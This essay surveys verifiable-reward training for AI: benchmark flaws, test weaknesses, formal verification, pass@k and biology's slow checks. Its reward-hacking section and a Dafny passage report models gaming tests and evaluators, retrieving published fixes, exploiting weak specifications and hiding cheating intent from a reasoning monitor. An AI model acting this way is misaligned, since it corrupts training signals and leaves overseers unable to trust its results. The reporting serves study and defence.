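In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

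They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task required a tool to read Python's type annotations, but its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the description. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For instance, one pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

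OpenAI had picked these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that could not guess what those tests required would score at most about 84% even if it solved everything else, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The projects are public, and every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix, including the exact condition. Memorisation is especially useful on flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. A higher score could therefore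 mean that a model had memorised more.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it had similar problems. Rajan reports that OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and that the benchmark's maintainers repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks for a second version.

The same flaws affect training tasks, where a false fail penalises correct work. Prime Intellect points out that running the original fix cannot reveal this problem, because that fix always uses the names and messages its tests check for.

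### Wrong solutions that tests accept

Rajan measured the opposite error by asking models to write edits that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Rajan then ran each edit that passed alongside the original fix on further inputs. In 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests had accepted an edit that behaved differently from the original fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Tests that are adequate for training one model may therefore accept too many wrong edits from a stronger one.

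Some of these differences concerned unusual inputs that the issue did not mention. But in 21.8% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's edit differed on an input that the issue described.

To see what tests had let through outside such attacks, Rajan examined 873 of the successful SWE-smith attempts that had served as training data. In 169 of them (19.4%), the code behaved differently from the original fix on a case that the issue described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these (6.9% of the total) to be wrong and most of the others to be harmless, for example because they returned items in a different order. The figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every attempt that either of two reviewers called wrong. No person checked the reviewers' judgements.

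So roughly nine in ten of these accepted attempts were probably right, and that error rate is below what training can tolerate in theory. Rajan also cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed later scores by only 0.20 percentage points. But the theory covers only random errors, and a test suite's errors are systematic. One of the 60 wrong edits recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. Another omitted security checks from a login service.

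### Code that a maintainer would accept

Code can pass thorough tests and still be hard to read or badly designed. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who had written the code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that these projects had actually merged, which suggests their reviewing was inconsistent. After an adjustment for this, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

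Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, is meant to apply the maintainers' standard automatically. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and turned their judgement into a list of criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

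Ordinary tests check some of the criteria. A language model can adapt these tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct solution is not rejected over a name like "get_annotation". The grading program also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model grades readability and design.

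One task asks for a function that prints every warning in a standard way. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The screen shows the same text as if the function had printed every line, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer required this to be fixed before the code could be merged.

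Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on work that the request does not mention but a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the merged code did not handle.

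| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 10 points to 28. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

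This kind of grading is much closer to what users want than a bare test suite, but it takes too much expert time to provide most training rewards. Writing criteria for Prime Intellect's 198,000 software tasks would take about 8 million hours of expert work, at 40 hours per task. The criteria for readability and design also depend on a model's scoring, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

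### Reward hacking

Weak tests do more harm when a model learns to look for their weaknesses. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make a program quit with a success code before the tests had run. A second model that read the first model's reasoning detected many such cases. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the second flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

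By 2026, agents commonly looked up the answer instead of working it out. Tasks made from past code changes have a published solution, which an agent with internet access may be able to download. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that obtained the published fix and built their own edit from it. Better tests would not catch this, because the fix is correct.

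The Qwen team measured how often one of its models took such shortcuts on training tasks, and how often those attempts passed. Across all attempts, 60.0% passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the code to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
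| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. This may be why most shortcuts were associated with below-average success, although agents may also cheat more on tasks they find hard. Retrieving the solution still worked, so RL would tend to reinforce it. The habit could also spread to tasks outside programming.

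The Qwen team then added a monitor that examines everything an agent does, alongside the judge that removes bad tasks. On three SWE-bench variants, the rate of solutions obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and that of honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, even though honest solutions increased by half. These figures depend on the team's ability to recognise hacks, because an undetected hack would count as an honest solution.

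Developers have tried other remedies. Xiaomi's team audited its agents throughout training and wrote training examples based on the hacks it had seen. Prime Intellect, which has seen hacking in its own training runs, keeps the tests out of the sandbox until the agent has finished. It considers this a partial solution because grading still happens in the same sandbox, and it plans to move grading elsewhere.

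Models can also search for loopholes so that developers can close them. Rajan cites a project in which one AI agent attacked a set of command-line tasks and another repaired them, which reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 12.1%. Such repairs need checking, because in Rajan's own experiments 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block a cheat also rejected the original fix. A model also judged whether the new tests worked, and 30 of the 61 positive judgements that could be checked by running the code were wrong. When Rajan kept only tests that passed on the original fix and failed on the wrong one, the method still produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

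### Rebuilding a game's source code

Some programming tasks already have a complete check. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the machine code that a computer runs. Publishers of commercial games usually release only the binary. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code that compiles to exactly the same binary, usually with the compiler the game's developers used.

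The check compares two files byte by byte. If they are identical, the two programs behave the same way on every input. The comparison takes very little computing. An agent can work on one function at a time and see where its version differs. The main loophole is pasting in the original machine code as raw data, but a project can forbid this.

AI agents have become very good at rebuilding games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. According to 404 Media, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

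Even this check does not cover readability. Compilers normally discard the names of variables and functions, so code full of names like "fun42638" can match as exactly as readable code. The check also requires a finished program to copy, which someone who wants new software does not have.

### Programs with proofs

Formal verification is a similarly strong check for new software. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every allowed input. In languages such as Dafny, an automatic solver finds the easy parts of the proof. For the rest, the programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

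The weak point is the specification, as with theorem statements in Lean. If it requires only that a sorting function return a list in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that the share of programs that passed the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during RL on Dafny tasks. Some of these programs, however, exploited weak specifications and did not implement the intended solution. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The task sets differ, so the figures do not show how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications. Mistranslated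 statements did AlphaProof little harm because it still had to find a valid proof, but a model that also writes the program can choose one that makes the proof trivial, and so learns to do that instead of implementing the intended solution.

Models also have few verified programs to learn from. GitHub has millions of Python repositories, but DafnyBench, the largest earlier public set of Dafny programs, has fewer than 800 files. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, had language models generate more. Their system divides the work into three jobs:

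- An initiator writes a small program with a specification and a proof.
- A fixer reads the verifier's error messages and tries to repair programs that fail.
- An extender adds something to programs that pass, such as a new function.

Programs that could go through many rounds of extension and repair averaged 268 lines, and the longest had more than 3,000. When a single agent had to write each program in one session, the average was 85 lines and the maximum was 128.

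Claude models did all three jobs at first, and Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on their successes. Qwen then continued alone, training on the accumulated successes after each round. A model in this position could raise its success rate just by writing simpler programs. To prevent this, Poesia and colleagues favoured rare ones. If a share P of all programs has a certain pattern of loops, a program with that pattern has a surprisal of −log P. Using logarithms to base 2, this is 1 bit for a pattern found in half of the programs and 10 bits for one found in about a thousandth. The average surprisal over the dataset is its entropy,

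H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over all patterns v. A million copies of one program have an entropy of zero. Each round of training used only the third of successful attempts whose programs were rarest on at least one of four features, such as loop pattern or proof length.

After five rounds, Qwen matched or beat the Claude models at all three jobs, and its programs were more varied on nearly every feature the method targeted. A November 2026 post about the project, the Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026), reported a total of more than 100,000 verified programs in three languages.

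Poesia and colleagues then used this data to train Qwen for two practical tasks and tested it mainly on human-written programs:

| Task | Attempts allowed | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding missing hints in Dafny | 16 | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Adding missing hints in Verus, a tool for the language Rust | 1 | 8.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Proving lemmas in Dafny | 1 | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

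The trained Qwen model solved more lemmas in one attempt than the original model did in 32 attempts (20.7%). Some of this gain comes from distillation, since the process began with Claude's programs. Qwen also learned to answer without reasoning first, which may explain why it remained far behind Claude on lemmas.

The system still depended on people for variety. Each initiator received a random README, the introductory file of a software project, from a set of 100,000 on GitHub. When Poesia and colleagues left out the READMEs, the model kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees. A sample of 128 programs contained 151 different subject words without the READMEs, compared with 555 with them. The share of attempts that produced a verified program also fell, from 23.0% to 12.8%.

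## Does the training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

After training on verified programs, the Qwen model in *Formal Disco* proved more lemmas in one attempt than the original model did in 32. The training may have created a new ability, or the original model might have caught up after a few hundred attempts, in which case training only made the model more likely to find proofs it could already find. Nearly every gain from RLVR raises the same question of whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model would not solve in any feasible number of attempts.

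The word "feasible" matters because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce a correct proof, but so would random typing.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

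pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). Training that raises the success rate of a single attempt to 60% would make the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve. If the base model succeeded only once in a million attempts, 100 attempts would almost certainly fail, and the same rise to 60% would extend the range of problems the model can solve.

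Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 50%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

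A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Its success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, according to a standard statistical rule used in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Evidence that the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RLVR only brings out abilities the model already has, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after the training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

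In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

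On the training problems, first-attempt accuracy more than quadrupled, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. On the 2024 AIME, another trained version of the model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

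Training can raise average accuracy while shrinking reach because it may make the model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model of the same size trained by distillation, on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the small model could have learned more than RLVR taught it.

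### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO under five kinds of reward. They evaluated it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

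| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, for half of all attempts | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a random verifier has no systematic effect, so the gain from random rewards needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues trace it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. The revised version of their paper attributes this increase to GRPO's clip function, which can strengthen whatever a model already tends to write.

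Writing code more often probably explains less than half of the gain from training with random rewards, which raised the score to about 71%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the score to only about 58%.

Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Results on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, fit this idea. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

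The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a paper's starting score is too low, some of the reported gain may come only from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected high-quality and task-focused text. When both trained on the same attempts, written by the earlier version, with the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later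 version gained 4.5. The runs varied enormously, and one took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%.

Random rewards therefore seem to help by luck, and only when pretraining has left the model close to a useful skill. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama models and the finished OLMo-2 mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. But correct rewards still worked best on the newest questions, so verifiers remain useful.

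### Right answers from wrong reasoning

pass@k can exaggerate what a base model can do, because many attempts mean many chances to guess. A program that picked one of the thousand possible AIME answers at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, without doing any mathematics.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. The base model caught up as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be right, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

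They also gave a theoretical reason why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, GRPO gives sound attempts a positive advantage on average and faulty ones a negative advantage. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the verifier checks only the answer.

Wen and colleagues' evidence has weaknesses. They used a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, although they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The advantage was much less clear on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

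Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. Of six very hard AIME problems that their base model answered correctly, it reasoned correctly at least once on five. Their base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible. However, Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron*, a 2025 project whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems for up to 1,024 attempts. Guessing explains part of the base models' success, but probably not all of it.

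### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

A trained model may also do badly at large k because its attempts resemble one another. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model wrote only 3.2.

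They then combined the two. At each point in an answer, the program compared the next token that each model considered most likely. Where the two differed, it used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. These are the results on 120 AIME problems:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
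| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained and base models solved the same number of problems within 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model and solved more problems within 256 attempts. The trained model had evidently learned useful choices that could not be seen in its own pass@256 score. The combination's lead over the base model could still be chance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found reasoning that the base model could not do.

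The useful choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain in accuracy. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", usually before checking its work. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the model when a check was worthwhile.

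### Problems the base model never solves

The clearest evidence of a new ability would be success on problems where the base model always fails. RLVR cannot easily produce such success, because a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on training.

Longer and more varied training is one possible remedy. Yue and colleagues' run lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 2025 project *ProRL* prolonged RL and reported new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in pass@k, according to Wen and colleagues. It suggested that earlier studies had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. More steps on the same problems may not be enough, since pass@256 kept falling throughout Yue and colleagues' run.

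In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each problem from a model to find problems just inside and just outside its reach, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. The model learned to imitate these solutions and then practised with ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than before training, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain comes from distillation, though the teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions.

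*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why some help is necessary. A learner with no clue about a k-bit answer needs 2^k − 1 accept-or-reject checks to be certain of finding it. A 20-bit answer, roughly a six-digit number, would take more than a million checks. Each well-chosen bit of information from an easier related problem halves that number. AlphaProof's practice on variants of a hard problem can help in this way, without a teacher who knows the answer.

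Wang and colleagues tested whether training on easy problems alone can be enough for models to solve harder ones. They invented four algebraic systems that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one of them, each state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet. They trained the models only on single operations, for 100 steps of GRPO, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

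After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the chains they had previously failed in all 128 attempts at least one time in eight, even though they had never practised a chain. Their average success rate on these newly solvable chains was about 60%. However, some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had already mastered.

### A proof made of familiar steps

Wang and colleagues explain their result by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time gets the whole chain right 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). Raising the success rate for each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole chain to 17%.

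By the definition at the start of this section, this example is not yet a new ability. At 0.24%, the base model would solve the chain at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. But longer chains change the answer, as the chance of getting every step right shows:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
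| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. The model would not complete the proof in any feasible number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99.9%, the model completes the proof in more than a third of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now prove a theorem that it couldn't before. For long arguments, then, both sides of the dispute are describing the same change, because making existing skills reliable enough gives the model a new ability.

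The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal. A model does better if it can detect its mistakes or retry the steps Lean rejects. The calculation also leaves out choosing the steps, which is the hardest part of many proofs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the problem set out the operations, whereas a mathematician has to work out which of many valid steps help prove the theorem.

### The 1911 test

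Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test in which nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the steps. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Many of the ingredients of general relativity were already in print, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's idea that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain, so a model could partly check its own theory by calculating whether it gave that figure.

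A success would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond the human text it learned from. It would not show which stage of training was responsible, unless the developers also gave the base model many attempts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might be too weak. The developers would also have to keep out later editions and misdated documents, since even one modern textbook could contain the answer.

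People working with a model can reach results that were not in the human data. No human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the one that Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof does not settle what RL contributed, because Anthropic has not published how Claude's base model would have done with many attempts. Lean could also check the proof completely, which would not be possible for a new theory of gravity.

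### Consequences for the data limit

If RLVR only brings out existing abilities, pretraining sets the limit, and developers who want to raise it need better text or a stronger teacher. Models could still improve a lot before reaching that limit. After Yue and colleagues' training, the model solved 28.3% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69.1% of them within 256 attempts.

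Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that more or better pretraining text can make later training much more effective, even when it has not improved the model's initial score. Two OLMo-2 versions each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

If training can give a model new abilities, the model needs less new text and more problems of gradually increasing difficulty, each with a reliable check. It can then use the steps it masters at one level in longer arguments at the next. The evidence from 2026 favours this view for skills that build on one another, provided the model sometimes succeeds or receives a little help. Studies of ordinary RLVR on a fixed set of problems have mostly not found new abilities.

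Whichever view is correct, practice cannot teach a model facts that nobody has recorded. For example, a model trained on the text available in 1911 could check a theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had spent decades measuring it.

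## What makes a field checkable, and why biology is hard

A physicist can test a theory of gravity by looking up Mercury's orbit, but to learn whether a new drug slows Alzheimer's disease, doctors have to give it to patients and wait. The training loop can spread easily only to fields where checking an answer requires little new experimentation or waiting.

### Six conditions

A check is useful for training if it meets six conditions:

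- People agree on what counts as a good answer.
- Each check costs little.
- The result comes back quickly.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The same attempt gets the same result every time.
- Attempts that pass the check do what people actually want.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, but combines the last two conditions under "low noise". They are worth separating because repeating a check can average out random errors but can't correct for measuring the wrong thing.

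Wei also wants a check to rank answers, not just pass or fail them. This matters when success is rare. Checking a guess at a 128-bit encryption key meets all six conditions, but there are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and a nearly correct guess fails in the same way as any other wrong guess, so training would have nothing to reward. Biology often has an advantage here because an experiment usually gives a measurement, such as grams of protein per litre, that shows which of two failures came closer.

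Wei's "verifier's law" (also called "verifier's rule") holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and nearly all popular ones are easy to check. But Wei also points out that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. The evidence therefore includes few tasks that could show the law to be wrong, and the law is probably better at predicting which tasks AI will solve first than at predicting the limits of its progress.

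### Checking compared with solving

The law relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Computer scientists make this idea precise with a class of problems called NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether any selection from a list of 100 whole numbers adds up to exactly one million. There are 2^100 selections, or about 10^30, but checking any one takes at most 99 additions. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve all NP problems quickly.

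In an NP problem, the solution is the evidence that it is right. Without such evidence, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the check is easy. A Lean proof also makes checking easy, because it contains every step.

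In other cases, too, checking an answer is not much easier than finding it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. It can also be hard to check that something does not exist, even when it would be easy to check that it does. Once someone points out a security hole in a program, another programmer can usually confirm it, but confirming that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack.

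Claims about what is best have the same difficulty. Suppose a chemist wants the cheapest mixture for making a protein, with 20 ingredients at five possible concentrations each. A few measurements can show that one mixture beats the current record, but showing that it is the best would mean ruling out about 95 trillion others, which would take some 260,000 years at a million tests a day. Checking that somebody has designed the best experiment is even harder, because an experiment's value depends on what scientists learn from it, and nobody knows what they would have learned from the experiments they rejected.

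In biology, a right answer rarely comes with evidence that it is right. The formula of a molecule that cures a disease looks much like the formula of one that doesn't. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test.

### How fast computers check proofs

Formal mathematics comes close to meeting all six conditions. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the company Axiom's online service for checking and editing Lean proofs, which has handled more than 500 million requests. On one machine with eight processors, the service checked 5,000 competition proofs at 2.09 per second, and half of the checks took about a second or less. Two other ways of running Lean gave the same verdict on every proof.

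Adding processors speeds up proof checking almost in proportion. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) tested a server for Isabelle, another formal language, and found that 32 parallel workers checked 24 times as many pieces of proof per minute as one worker did. It also reports a speed of about 20 whole proofs a second for a Lean server with 64 processor cores.

Even so, checking can slow down training in mathematics. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) used 64 Lean processes to score batches of 1,024 proofs. Each batch took about seven minutes, or 40% of a training step. Checks timed out after 60 seconds. When the researchers allowed more time for proofs that had timed out, 58.1% of those that then got a verdict were valid, so most of these had been wrongly counted as failures.

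Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, and the predictions were right 87.8% of the time. Using predictions for checks that Lean had not finished after about 90 seconds shortened each training step by 31%. The trained prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% when Lean checked every proof. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds made batches as fast as using predictions did but produced a worse prover, so an imperfect estimate can be more useful for training than a perfect check that takes too long.

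### Hours, weeks and decades

Biological checks are slow mainly because living processes take time. Stephen Malina, an engineer at the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gives typical figures in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*. Putting the gene for a fluorescent protein into bacteria takes a few days and costs less than $100. A full round of experiments with mice usually takes at least two to four weeks and costs $1,000 or more. Mahajan writes in *AI After Drug Development* that Alzheimer's trials can take decades to reach their main result.

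The wait matters so much because each step of reinforcement learning needs the results of the one before. The table shows how long a run with as many steps as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would spend waiting for different kinds of check:

| Check | Wait per step | Total wait for 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of Lean proofs | 7 minutes | 7 weeks |
| A 20-hour biochemical reaction | 20 hours | 24 years |
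| An experiment with mice | 2 weeks | 400 years |
| A ten-year trial in patients | 10 years | 104,000 years |

More computers would shorten the wait for Lean, but more laboratory equipment only lets scientists run more reactions side by side, and each reaction still takes 20 hours. Developers could use fewer, larger steps, and some useful training runs are short. With a 20-hour reaction at each step, Wang and colleagues' 100 steps would involve about 12 weeks of waiting, which is feasible.

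Failures also take longer to explain in biology than in software, where a programmer can start testing explanations for a bug within minutes. Malina describes a cell culture that does not grow. The cause could be a badly prepared medium, an ingredient added at the wrong moment or a slight temperature difference inside the incubator. Each test takes days and may rule out only one of these.

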